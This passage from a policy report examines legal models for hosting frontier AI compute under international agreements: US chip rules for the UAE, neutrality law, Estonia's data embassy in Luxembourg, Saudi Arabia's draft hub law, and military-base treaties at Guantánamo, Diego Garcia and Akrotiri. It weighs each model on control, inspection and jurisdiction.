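Several parts of the arrangement would work in a wider agreement. A treaty could keep a public list of approved operators and require approval of end users too, so that a trusted company could not pass chips to an untrusted one. Approvals could expire unless renewed, so that the operator would have to show that it still complies. The November rule adds a method for counting linked data centres together and makes the operator responsible for a change of use long after delivery. Its threshold is nearly fifty times the MIRI draft's, so a strict treaty would need a lower one.

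Enforcement is much harder to copy. The UAE accepts American conditions because it wants American chips and protection. Few other states could impose such terms, and a rival such as China would hardly agree that its declared sites must satisfy the US Commerce Department to receive hardware. An international body could take over the list and the approvals, as the Coalition Technical Body would under the MIRI draft, but it could withhold chips only if the chip-making states agreed to sell through it.

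The other obstacle is that the United States can change the terms by itself. Between May 2025 and November 2026 it dropped a global system of chip controls, opened the UAE to approved companies and then restricted whom those companies could serve. American law exempts such rules from public notice and comment, and the July rule was in force four days before its official publication. The UAE got what it wanted in July, but with no guarantee that it would last. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower export status under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

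A host that cannot rely on its supplier has good reason to buy chips early and seek other partners. MGX has increased its investment in a data centre near Paris that will serve the French AI developer Mistral, and the critics read this as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. Under a multilateral limit, early buying would be dangerous because a state planning a breakout would also do it. Negotiators could reduce the incentive by guaranteeing replacement parts and a fixed allowance of new chips to any host that passes inspection, and by requiring the other parties' consent before a supplier changes those terms. Washington would then lose the freedom it used in November to tighten controls quickly.

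The other parties would also have to accept existing bilateral promises, and more may soon follow. Leber and his co-authors expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. Each such deal would probably include a pledge to keep China away from the hardware. But an agreement that included China would require access to the same sites, since China would want inspectors it trusts inside any building that could hold a forbidden training run. The United States and the UAE would have to amend their deal before a Chinese inspector, or an international one who reported to China, could enter the campus.

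## Neutral hosts and data embassies

A neutral host, meaning a state outside the rivalry between the United States and China, might be able to admit inspectors from both countries. The law of neutrality limits what a neutral state may allow on its territory while other states are at war. Data embassy agreements, a newer kind of treaty, restrict the host's power over a foreign state's servers.

### What neutrality law covers

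In law, a neutral is a state that takes no part in a war between other states. Many of the rules on neutrality come from the 1907 Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*. Article 1 makes a neutral's territory inviolable. The warring states may not move troops or munitions across it or set up stations there to communicate with their forces, and the neutral must not let them. A neutral's use of force to stop them does not count as a hostile act.

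A neutral state may still trade. It need not stop companies from exporting arms to either side, or stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone lines that belong to it or to private owners. If it restricts these things, it must treat both sides alike. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs also says that a neutral state must ensure its own defence, a duty that prospective hosts may overlook.

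Some states are permanently neutral. The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and Austria declared its own in a constitutional law in 1955. But Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though Prussia had promised by treaty in 1839 to respect Belgian neutrality. A neutral country can also give up its neutrality, because international law does not oblige it to remain neutral, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022).

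The law of neutrality applies only to wars between states, so it does little to support a compute agreement in peacetime. A neutral host could seize a foreign cluster, cut its power or use it for a forbidden training run without breaking that law. The owner would need a separate treaty to protect the cluster from the host.

### Whether a site running military AI could be neutral

The communications rules in the 1907 Hague Convention V were written with telegraphs in mind, so lawyers can apply them to AI only by analogy. Article 3 forbids a belligerent to build a wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. It also forbids a belligerent to use a station it built there before the war for purely military purposes, unless the station also serves the public. By analogy, if the US Army ran its own cluster in Switzerland to choose targets, Switzerland would have to stop that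 use once the United States was at war.

Article 8, by contrast, supports letting a commercial cloud serve armies, because a neutral need not stop them from using privately owned lines. But an AI system might pick bombing targets, not just carry messages as a telephone line does. The *Tallinn Manual* states that a neutral may not knowingly let belligerents conduct hostile cyber operations from equipment on its territory, and that the other side may act if the neutral fails to stop them. A site that ran targeting software during a war would therefore have a weak claim to neutral protection, whoever owned it.

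Training is harder to classify. A company could train a military model on neutral soil and send the finished files to an army abroad. That looks like an arms export, which a neutral state may permit under Article 7. Negotiators who wanted to keep military work out of a neutral site would therefore have to ban it in the agreement.

The duty to treat both sides alike would also conflict with American chip controls. Article 9 requires a neutral state to make private owners of telegraph and telephone lines treat both belligerents equally. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing a data centre with controlled chips can rent to Chinese companies, but not to American ones. If the same duty applied to data centres, a neutral host in a war between the United States and China would risk its chip supply if it ended this unequal treatment and its neutrality if it did not.

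A neutral country already has less certain access to chips than a US ally. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to Switzerland while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

### Switzerland and the sanctions of 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland cited its neutrality in refusing to apply European Union sanctions directly (SwissCommunity, *Questions over Swiss neutrality*). Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions and said it would freeze the assets of the people and companies on the list. *Switzerland joins EU sanctions against Russia despite neutral status since 1815* (Shields and Koltrowitz, 2022) called this a sharp deviation from traditional neutrality.

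The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs defended the decision by distinguishing the law of neutrality from neutrality policy. The law bars a neutral state from giving military favours to a warring party, and the government found the sanctions compatible with it. Neutrality policy covers everything else a neutral state does to keep its neutrality credible, and the government decides it case by case. The department added that Switzerland had adopted most EU sanctions, in whole or in part, since the 1990s.

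An article in E-International Relations disputes the legal half of this defence. Article 7 of the convention covers anything useful to an army, and Article 9 requires a neutral to apply any restriction on such goods to both belligerents. The objection is strong for AI chips, which are plainly useful to an army, but weaker for a freeze on an oligarch's bank account.

For a facility owner, the legal answer matters less than how quickly the change happened. If a sanctioned company had owned a cluster near Zurich, a freeze could have stopped it from selling the chips, paying its suppliers or taking the machines home. The Swiss government says it resists writing a definition of neutrality into law because it wants room to adapt. A company planning to keep billions of dollars' worth of chips in Switzerland would want the government to have less flexibility.

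American and European owners might trust Switzerland more because it sided with their governments in 2022. Russia drew the opposite conclusion, and in August 2022 it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral. China would have to consider what Switzerland would do to Chinese clusters in a war over Taiwan, which a future Swiss government would decide.

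### The Estonian servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy is meant to address a different problem, the host's power over servers on its own soil. In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks disrupted Estonia's banks, newspapers and government websites. Ten years later Estonia arranged to keep copies of important state records in Luxembourg, and by 2019 it was storing terabytes of data there, according to Euronews (2019). Estonia could have rented space from an ordinary cloud provider, but Patrick Houtsch, who ran Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews that the embassy's immunity was the innovative part.

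The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Its ten articles appear in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill put to Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement.

| Article | What the two states agreed |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in full working order and admits its representative. Estonia owns the equipment. |
| 3 | No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody may search or seize the premises. |
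| 4 | Luxembourg protects the premises as well as it protects its own. |
| 5 | Estonia's equipment and software licences have immunity from every form of legal process. |
| 6 | The data count as Estonian state archives, which nobody may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, which get the same treatment as an embassy's. |
| 7 | Estonia may not use the premises in ways that conflict with the agreement's purpose or with international law. |
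| 8 | Three arbitrators settle disputes that the two states cannot resolve themselves. |
| 9–10 | Changes need both states' consent. Either state may end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg hands the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. |

These clauses all suit a few racks of records better than they would a frontier cluster. One example is the emergency exception in Article 3, which has no equivalent in the 1961 Vienna Convention governing embassies. A fire in a server room is easy to recognise, but a host could also claim that a suspected forbidden training run was an emergency, and the agreement does not specify who decides before the police go in. An AI treaty could make use of this gap by defining which emergencies justify entry and who may declare one.

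Article 5 of Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg gives equipment immunity because it belongs to the Estonian state. Companies own most frontier chips, so a host would have to grant the same immunity to private property, and its parliament might object to putting a foreign company beyond the reach of creditors and courts. The agreement also gives no immunity to people. This matters little when technicians visit only occasionally, but a large cluster needs staff on site every day, and the host could, without entering the building, arrest an engineer who knows the passwords.

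Arbitration would be too slow. Each state has two months to name an arbitrator, and if the tribunal is still incomplete after three, either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing members. A 100-megawatt AI site would lose more than $500 million in those three months if the host cut its power, and a forbidden training run could finish by then.

Two years' notice is more useful to an owner because a company needs about that long to build a data centre elsewhere. The promise to return equipment only to the owner is also worth copying. If Estonia had no recognisable government, perhaps because Russia had occupied it, Luxembourg would have to guard the servers as it guards its own archives until a legal representative appeared.

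### Whether the protection reaches other states

Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham thinks the data embassy model shows that a state can exercise sovereignty over its data outside its territory. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she argues that states can keep control of servers abroad by combining specially written treaties with suitable technology. She describes the Luxembourg site as having diplomatic status under a unique treaty regime and examines what other states owe it under diplomatic law, the law of war and the principle of sovereignty.

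Luxembourg's government was more cautious in 2017. It told parliament that the centre was not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention did not apply to it, although its privileges were modelled on that convention. Luxembourg owes Estonia the same protection either way, but the centre's status matters for other states, because a treaty between two states normally creates no duties for a third. China or Russia would still have to respect Luxembourg's sovereignty and the law of war, but the bilateral agreement alone would not oblige them to treat the building as an embassy. A treaty on declared compute could fix this if all the main AI powers signed it and recognised each host site.

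### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia proposed to offer similar guarantees to many customers at once. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. O'Connell, in *KSA*, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title and otherwise refers to "advanced technologies". Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes the hubs as data centres or clearly separated parts of them.

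| Hub | Who runs it | Which law applies | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | The guest country's | A treaty with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A company whose compliance the guest country guarantees | The guest country's | A treaty, plus an agreement with the operator |
| Virtual | An approved service provider | That of the customer's home country, for the customer's content only | Saudi approval of the provider |

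A private hub would cover more than Estonia's arrangement does, because the treaty could grant immunities to staff as well as to the premises, data and technology. An extended hub comes closest to how companies run frontier AI, since it lets a private operator work under its own country's law.

Under Saudi Arabia's draft AI law, the country's authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). Its Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Protections for virtual hubs would last 120 days after termination, compared with Luxembourg's 24 months' notice. The treaty would set the period for the other two kinds of hub. A customer can copy out its files in 120 days, but an operator could hardly move a large cluster in that time.

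Under the draft, Saudi Arabia could also act in virtual hubs if it reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state. A neutral host would need such a power to keep its territory out of other states' wars, because otherwise it would have no lawful way to stop military work in a building it had promised not to enter. Luxembourg has this problem under its agreement with Estonia. Article 7 forbids misuse of the premises, but Luxembourg has no right to check for it.

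Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft hub law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists many other AI and data rules the kingdom issued in 2026, up to July, but not the hub law. The country has meanwhile gone ahead with the hardware. Computer Weekly linked the draft to a plan to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

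### The World Economic Forum's framework

Other governments have tried variants. Monaco made its own agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, and Bahrain has a law that lets foreign states apply their own rules to approved cloud sites there. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offered a common template, which it hopes will spare governments from negotiating each agreement from nothing. It has five principles:

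- legal robustness, including clear rules on access and disputes
- interoperability
- well-assured operations with safety evaluation
- resilience, including the right to encrypt data without giving anyone else the keys
- an exit route, so that a guest can take its data and work elsewhere

The framework allows either a treaty, as in Luxembourg, or a domestic law of the host, as in Bahrain. A domestic law is faster to put in place, but the host's legislature can repeal it, so a guest with billions of dollars' worth of chips at stake should prefer a treaty.

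Some of the framework's recommendations would help a compute agreement. It recommends independent audits, a log of every request for access by the host or third parties, and regular oversight, perhaps by a joint commission. But the commission would serve the guest and the host. The framework gives other states no right to know what the machines are doing, and its encryption principle would make it harder for them to find out. The framework is also voluntary.

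Switzerland wants to be one of the hosts. At the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2026, Alexandre Fasel, the state secretary for foreign affairs, promoted the country's neutrality and stability and offered access to the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Alps has about 10,700 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, whereas OpenAI's site in Abilene had some 100,000 newer chips by the end of 2025.

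At the same session the forum's Cathy Li said that many countries had decided to keep training at home and let only the running of models cross borders. A treaty against breakout would need the reverse. The likely guest states also differ from those such a treaty would mainly concern. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15 per cent of nations in unstable regions will have data embassy agreements by 2029. Gartner's analyst says that interest is led by small, highly digitised states under threat. These states own few frontier chips.

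### The charge of sovereignty washing

Critics doubt that a data embassy gives a state much independence. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, by Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, calls the model a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. It suggests that data embassies may amount to "sovereignty washing", in which a state advertises control it does not have. Microsoft helped test Estonia's plan, and firms such as Dell EMC and Ericsson supported its government cloud. Saudi Arabia's project relies on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle.

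The criticism is fair if the aim is independence from the United States. Luxembourg can promise that its own police will stay out, but it cannot exempt an American cloud company from American law. Since 2018, that law has let US courts order such companies to hand over data they control in other countries. The criticism is less fair to Estonia, which mainly wanted its records to survive an attack on Estonia. Foreign-made servers can store those records safely enough. A frontier cluster would depend much more heavily on foreign suppliers than Estonia's data embassy does.

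### How much compute a neutral could power

A frontier site also needs far more electricity than a set of government records. A 5-gigawatt campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi, running at full load all year, would use

5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43,800 GWh, or about 44 TWh

The World Economic Forum cites an estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, so this campus would add more than a tenth to that total. The national figures below are rounded recent totals.

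| Possible host | Yearly electricity use | A 5 GW campus as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | about 6 TWh | roughly 700% |
| Switzerland | about 57 TWh | 77% |
| Saudi Arabia | about 400 TWh | 11% |

Saudi Arabia could host such a campus, but its close military ties with the United States would make it an odd choice of neutral host for China. Luxembourg could not host one, and it already imports most of its electricity. As a founding member of NATO, it is not neutral either. Switzerland would have to nearly double its electricity supply, and it usually imports power in winter, which would give its EU neighbours some influence over the site.

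A 500-megawatt site is more realistic for Switzerland, at about 8 per cent of its electricity use. At the ratio of chips to power estimated for the Gulf projects, it would hold about 440,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.6 per cent of the world's stock. Neutral countries of this size could not host the world's whole stock. Even if every AI chip were as efficient as Nvidia's Blackwell, the stock would need about 20 gigawatts, or 170 TWh a year, three times Switzerland's total electricity use. The real figure is higher because many chips are older.

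A site of that size is still large enough to be dangerous. At half its top 16-bit speed, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in five or six days. Neutral hosting could therefore put one or two important clusters outside the rivals' territory, and anyone who took control of one would have enough compute for a breakout.

### From government records to frontier training

Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg works partly because its contents are worth little to the host. Luxembourg has no use for Estonia's land register, and Estonia would still have the originals if Luxembourg broke its promise. But anyone can use AI chips, and their owner can't restore them from a backup, so the host's temptation to break its promise grows with the size of the cluster.

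Secrecy is the other difficulty. No other state needs to know what is in Estonia's archive, so Estonia and Luxembourg could seal it. The parties to an AI treaty would need to know what a frontier cluster was doing, and Article 3 would keep them out along with the Luxembourg police. The guest state can solve this by consenting in the treaty to entry by named inspectors. The site would then be closed to the host but open to the inspectors, which no existing data embassy provides.

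Someone would also have to defend the site. Article 4 leaves that to Luxembourg, the ally Estonia chose as host. Luxembourg's army is tiny, but an attack on it would be an attack on NATO. A true neutral has to rely on its own forces, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs rules out NATO membership as incompatible with neutrality. Switzerland's defence also depends on foreign suppliers. It ordered Patriot air-defence systems from the United States in 2022, and in July 2025 the US government told it that deliveries would be late because Ukraine had priority.

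The owners could not rely on their own troops to guard the site, since a neutral state may not let a belligerent's forces use its territory. The rival powers could instead promise not to attack it, and each would have a reason to keep the promise while it had chips there. That reason would weaken if a war began and one side thought the other was getting more out of the cluster. The promise would also not bind anyone outside the agreement.

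### How a neutral host does on the four tests

A neutral host would have as much physical control over the machines as the Emirates, but less reason to use it. Switzerland and Luxembourg attract banks, companies and other governments by being reliable, and seizing one client's machines would frighten the rest. Neither has a large AI industry that could quickly use a seized cluster. The bigger risk is that a great power presses a small host to act on its behalf, as China might do in Malaysia.

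Outside inspectors have no right of entry under the existing texts. A neutral host could still do better than the Abu Dhabi campus, because it could admit American and Chinese inspectors on equal terms without breaking a promise to either government. Negotiators would first have to write a clause granting that access.

Legal protection is the arrangement's best feature. The Estonian agreement covers the building, the machines, the data and the communications, while the Abu Dhabi framework covers none of these. A version for frontier compute would also have to cover staff and privately owned chips, and it should provide for a ruling within days. The protection would still depend on the host's good faith, and it would not protect the site from a missile attack.

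Neutral hosting would do little about concentration. Ten 500-megawatt sites would together hold only as much compute as the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. American companies would probably own and run most of the sites, so the United States would keep its nationality jurisdiction over those companies even if compute were spread more evenly across countries. To change that, the parties to the agreement would have to reserve space for other countries' operators and persuade the United States to let those operators buy the chips.

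## Military-base law as a model for foreign-controlled sites

An owner that does not want to rely on a neutral host's good faith could ask to run the site itself, as armies do at their bases abroad. Governments have been writing treaties for such bases for more than a century. These treaties give the foreign power anything from shared criminal jurisdiction to full sovereignty over the land. Their clauses are a starting point for an agreement on a data centre that one state controls on another's soil.

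### Shared jurisdiction under NATO's rules

A status-of-forces agreement leaves the land under the host's law and decides which state may put the foreign troops on trial. NATO's members signed the best-known one in 1951, and its text appears in the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951). Under Article VII, if a soldier's act breaks only one state's law, only that state may try the soldier. The same rule applies to security offences such as espionage and breaches of official secrecy. If the act breaks both states' laws, both have jurisdiction. The visiting state has the first right to prosecute when the offence harmed only its own property, security or personnel, or when the accused was carrying out official duties. The host has the first right in every other case.

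The state with the first right can waive it, and must give "sympathetic consideration" to a request for a waiver in an important case. Hosts often agreed in the early years. The U.S. Senate's *Operation of Article VII, NATO Status of Forces Treaty* reports that foreign authorities waived their first right over American military personnel about 58 per cent of the time in the year to November 1961.

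The agreement deals more with people than with buildings. Visiting units may police the premises they occupy, but no clause bars the host's officials from entering, and the host's law governs the use of land and buildings unless a contract provides otherwise. The agreement covers only soldiers, civilians employed by the visiting armed forces, and their families, so an engineer working for a private AI company would fall outside it, even one from the visiting state.

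### Leases at Guantánamo Bay and Diego Garcia

A lease gives the foreign power control of the ground as well. In the U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903), Cuba leases land and water at Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty", while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". Cuba had little choice, because Washington had pressed it to promise naval stations in its constitution. A second lease in 1934 raised the rent from $2,000 to $4,085 a year and set no end date, according to History News Network.

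Under its lease of Guantánamo Bay from Cuba, the United States may use the land for coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose". Since 2002 it has also held terrorism suspects there, and Cuba has had no means of stopping it. A host that leased out a data centre on these terms would have the same trouble stopping forbidden training runs.

Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean with a joint British and American base, has a more modern lease that has not taken effect. Britain separated the island and the rest of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain must end its administration there. Under the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Mauritius Concerning the Chagos Archipelago* (2025), Mauritius would become sovereign over the whole archipelago and authorise Britain to exercise Mauritian rights on Diego Garcia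 for 99 years. Britain would police the island, control who and what enters, and pay £165 million a year for three years, then £120 million a year. Mauritius would keep the right to regulate commerce unrelated to the base, but could use it only if Britain agreed in a joint commission.

By April 2026 the British government had shelved the legislation needed for its treaty to surrender the Chagos Islands because the United States had withdrawn its support. Frost (2026), in *What Next for the Chagos Islands?*, explains that Britain and the United States would first have to amend their own 1966 agreement on the islands. The Institute for Security Studies' *Mauritius* (2026) links the American reversal to tensions over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States attack Iran from Diego Garcia. Melley (2026), in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, reports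 that in September President Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal" and the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support.

Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that Britain could lawfully ratify anyway, partly because the 1966 agreement lets one side end it with two years' notice. The obstacle therefore seems to be political. The base's main user has blocked a deal between the two states that dispute the land. At a leased AI site, the state that supplies the chips could block a deal in the same way.

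### British sovereignty in Cyprus

Under the *Treaty concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus* (1960), Britain kept the areas around Akrotiri and Dhekelia, about 3 per cent of the island, as its own territory rather than leasing them from the new republic. They remain British and have their own police, courts and prison, but no fence separates them from the rest of Cyprus. Al-Monitor (2022) reported that about 12,000 Cypriots lived there alongside 5,662 British troops and family members.

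In a declaration attached to the treaty, Britain said it would develop the areas only for military purposes. It also said it would not allow civilian commercial or industrial enterprises unconnected with military requirements, or customs posts on the boundary. Britain and Cyprus loosened the limits in May 2022 so that Cypriots who own land there could build homes and businesses, according to International Business Times' *Britain, Cyprus Hail 'New Era' On Military Land*. Cyprus wanted that change for its own citizens and might object if Britain let an American AI company build there.

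The areas' future is now in dispute. A drone hit the British air base at Akrotiri on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. On 1 December President Nikos Christodoulides again called for Britain to withdraw and described the bases as a "colonial remnant", according to Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026). Britain maintains that their status is not open to change, but Christodoulides said in November that London "has not ruled out discussing" the matter, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026).

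Cyprus promised in 1960 not to demand the areas back, but that has not settled their status. Scholars such as Hadjigeorgiou, in *Decolonising Cyprus 60 Years after Independence*, have examined whether the areas are lawful at all. On a smaller scale, villagers protested in September against as many as 68 new British antennae and complained that nobody had consulted them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Akrotiri villagers protest planned new British listening antennae* (2026).

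### A stolen model under four treaties

Suppose an American company runs an AI data centre on each kind of site and hires an engineer who is a citizen of the host state. The engineer copies a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and sells them. The table shows who would handle the case if the police caught the engineer on the site.

| Site | Who arrests | Who tries | Who hears an appeal |
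|---|---|---|---|
| Under the NATO agreement | Host police, perhaps after foreign military police detain the engineer | Host courts | Higher host courts |
| Guantánamo Bay | US officers | A US federal court | A US appeals court, then possibly the Supreme Court |
| Diego Garcia, under the 2025 treaty | British authorities, who hand the engineer to Mauritius | Mauritian courts, unless Mauritius waives its right | Higher Mauritian courts, then the Privy Council in London |
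| Akrotiri | Base-area police | The base areas' Resident Judge's Court | The Senior Judges' Court, then the Privy Council |

Under the NATO agreement, the visiting state's military authorities cannot try a citizen or resident of the host state who is not a member of their forces, even if the weights are an official secret. The United States could charge the engineer under its own law, but it would have to request extradition, and many countries do not extradite their own citizens. An American engineer on the company's payroll would also face the host's courts, because the agreement does not cover company staff.

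If the US Air Force employed the American engineer, the first right to prosecute a theft of the model would depend on who owned it. The United States would have that right if the model was its own property. If the model belonged to the company, the host country would have it, unless the United States could show that the theft was solely an offence against American security.

At Guantánamo the United States would handle the whole case. Under American law, crimes committed outside every federal court district are tried in the district where the accused first arrives. If the engineer escaped across the fence, the *Lease to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (1903) would require Cuba to hand over the fugitive on demand, but Cuba might refuse because the two governments are on such bad terms. The example is partly out of date, because the last Cubans who commuted to the base retired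 in 2012.

Under the treaty on Diego Garcia, Mauritius would have the first right to try its own nationals, except those who serve in the British or American armed forces or work directly for the US government. It would therefore have the first right to try Mauritians employed by contractors, who would be common because the treaty favours Mauritian contractors in hiring. Until the treaty takes effect, criminal jurisdiction still falls under the 1966 notes between Britain and the United States, which the Mauritian radio station Top FM reproduces and to which Mauritius is not a party.

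At Akrotiri, a Cypriot officer would probably arrest the engineer, since all but the four most senior police officers are local Greek and Turkish Cypriots, according to the Sovereign Base Areas Administration. The courts apply the base areas' own law, which is based on the colony's laws of 1960 and follows the Republic of Cyprus's laws as far as possible. The republic's courts may try some cases in which both the accused and the complainant are Cypriot. An American company would not qualify, but it might if it ran the site through a Cypriot subsidiary.

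The engineer could also drive out of the base area without passing a checkpoint, and the British would then need help from the Republic of Cyprus's police. Local staff have reason to doubt that base courts favour them. They challenged pay cuts and lost, according to Landmark Chambers' *Senior Judges' Court of the Sovereign Base Areas in Cyprus*.

The NATO agreement's rules on evidence create a problem for data centres that its drafters could not have foreseen. The agreement requires both states to help collect evidence and, in proper cases, to hand over objects connected with the crime, though the owner can insist on their return by a certain date. Return is enough for a stolen rifle, but the host's investigators could copy a drive that holds model weights before giving it back, and the owner would no longer have sole control of the model. The 2025 treaty has almost the same clause. A version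 for data centres should keep the weights in the owner's hands and let a court-appointed expert examine them there.

A conviction would not recover the copy that the engineer sold. Criminal jurisdiction helps mainly through deterrence, and an engineer who expects a sympathetic home court to sentence them may accept the risk.

### How base rights end

The treaties differ as much in how they end as in how much control they give.

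| Arrangement | How it can end |
|---|---|
| NATO agreement | Any member can leave with one year's notice |
| Guantánamo Bay | Both states agree, or the United States abandons the base |
| Diego Garcia, 2025 treaty | After 99 years unless both states extend it; earlier only if Britain fails to pay, or over an armed attack on Mauritius |
| Akrotiri and Dhekelia | No end date; if Britain gives the areas up, they pass to Cyprus |

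The armed-attack ground covers only an attack or the threat of one by Britain, or an attack on Mauritius launched directly from the base. If Mauritius invoked either ground, Britain would have 30 days to reply, the joint commission could discuss the matter for three months, and Britain would then have 30 more days to begin arbitration. Britain could therefore keep the base for about five months before a tribunal began to form. These terms would protect an AI company from a host that wanted a better price. But a forbidden training run is not a ground for termination, and such a run could finish in two weeks on a large site.

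Hosts that want foreign troops out rarely wait for such a process. French forces left Mali in August 2022 after relations with its military government collapsed. Burkina Faso gave French troops a month to leave in January 2023. Niger's army seized power in July 2023 and cancelled the country's military agreements with France within days. France at first refused to leave because it did not recognise the new government, but its last soldiers left in December. In March 2024 Niger also revoked its agreement with the United States, and American forces withdrew by mid-September, leaving behind a drone base at Agadez that had cost about $110 million to build.

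Armies can leave within months because most of their equipment can be moved. Chips can be moved too, but a new data centre takes about two years to build, so the owner might have nowhere to install them. Niger's rulers also wanted the soldiers gone more than they wanted the equipment. The host of an AI cluster might be glad to see the foreign staff leave but keep the chips, as Russia kept aircraft leased from foreign companies.

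Hosts can also use the threat of eviction to raise the rent. In 2009 Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close the American air base at Manas, then let the Americans stay when the rent rose from $17.4 million to $60 million a year. The base still closed in 2014. Cuba has refused for decades to cash the American rent cheques for Guantánamo Bay, in protest against the lease. This has not won back the land, because non-payment is the only financial ground that could help a landlord reclaim it, and the United States keeps paying.

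Rent would be a minor cost for an AI site. Britain's first annual payment for Diego Garcia, £165 million, is little more than a month's revenue from the 100-megawatt site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled. A host that knew this would probably ask for a share of the computing power instead of rent.

### What a data centre lacks that a base has

Most hosts accept an ally's soldiers because they expect protection from them. Where that motive is missing, as at Guantánamo, the base began under pressure from a stronger power. A data centre offers the host income and some computing power but no protection, so the host has less reason to surrender jurisdiction. The full sovereignty model is probably out of reach, because no independent state today is likely to give up territory as Cyprus did to gain independence. A lease is conceivable, but the Emirati campus shows that a rich host can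 attract American operators without granting one.

Military-base agreements are a poor match for private companies. Guantánamo's lease bars any commercial or industrial enterprise, and the Cyprus declaration allows only those connected with military needs. A company data centre that served ordinary customers would break the lease and probably the declaration. Governments could extend the rules to companies. Germany already gives the employees of some American military contractors the status of the force's own civilian staff. As with Estonia's data embassy, governments would also have to extend the protections for state property to a company's chips. In Cyprus, for example, the republic may not expropriate British government property, but British authorities may guard a contractor's property only if a military contract requires it.

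The base treaties contain one useful idea about electricity. The Dhekelia power station is on the Republic of Cyprus's territory, so the 1960 treaty lets Britain send in its own staff and equipment if the station lacks the people or machinery to supply the base. The clause does not cover a host that deliberately cuts the supply, as Cuba did with Guantánamo's water in 1964. The US Navy responded by building a desalination plant.

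A data centre would be harder to run without the host's utilities than a military base. A 100-megawatt site running all year would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours, roughly a sixth of the electricity that the Republic of Cyprus generates. To be independent of the host, it would need its own power plant and a port for importing fuel. Guantánamo and Akrotiri are on the coast, but an inland campus such as the one in Abu Dhabi would depend on the host's roads or pipelines for fuel.

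Foreign soldiers could stop the host's police at the gate, which would solve the problem that a neutral host cannot. The host would still have leverage through power, visas and fuel. An American lease in Abu Dhabi would concentrate control further, because American courts and guards would take over powers the Emirati state now has there.

### Whether a rival would accept the site as verified

To China, an American-controlled enclave abroad would look much like a site in Texas, because the US government would command the operator in both. The enclave might even be worse than an ordinary foreign site, because the host's police could enter an ordinary site and see what is happening, but could not enter the enclave. Its one advantage over Texas is that China could press the host to cut the power in a crisis, but that would not be enough if China needed to know what the chips were computing before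 the crisis began.

Diego Garcia shows that a host state may know little about what foreign forces keep on its territory. Mauritius, unlike the United States, is a party to the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Yet according to the introduction published with the 2025 agreement, Mauritius would have minimal authority over nuclear-capable American forces there, and the extent of any American nuclear presence is unclear. Under Article 7, the agreement does not bind either party to a treaty it has not joined. If a future host joined an AI agreement but the foreign power on its soil did not, a similar clause would leave inspectors with no right of entry, even if the host had promised them access.

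One remedy could be to adapt another part of the same treaty, which allows the United States, though not a party, to raise issues in the joint commission of Britain and Mauritius and send a representative to its meetings. An AI treaty could give the same rights to an international inspectorate or a rival state. It would also have to grant entry to the building, because a representative who can only raise questions depends on the controlling power for answers. A rival state would also want to keep its right of entry if the host and the tenant fell into dispute.

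China would probably ask for its own enclave in return, and some country would have to agree to host it. Even then, each side would be hiding its work behind its own guards, and neither could verify the other's work unless its inspectors could visit the other's enclave.

### Data centres as the new military bases

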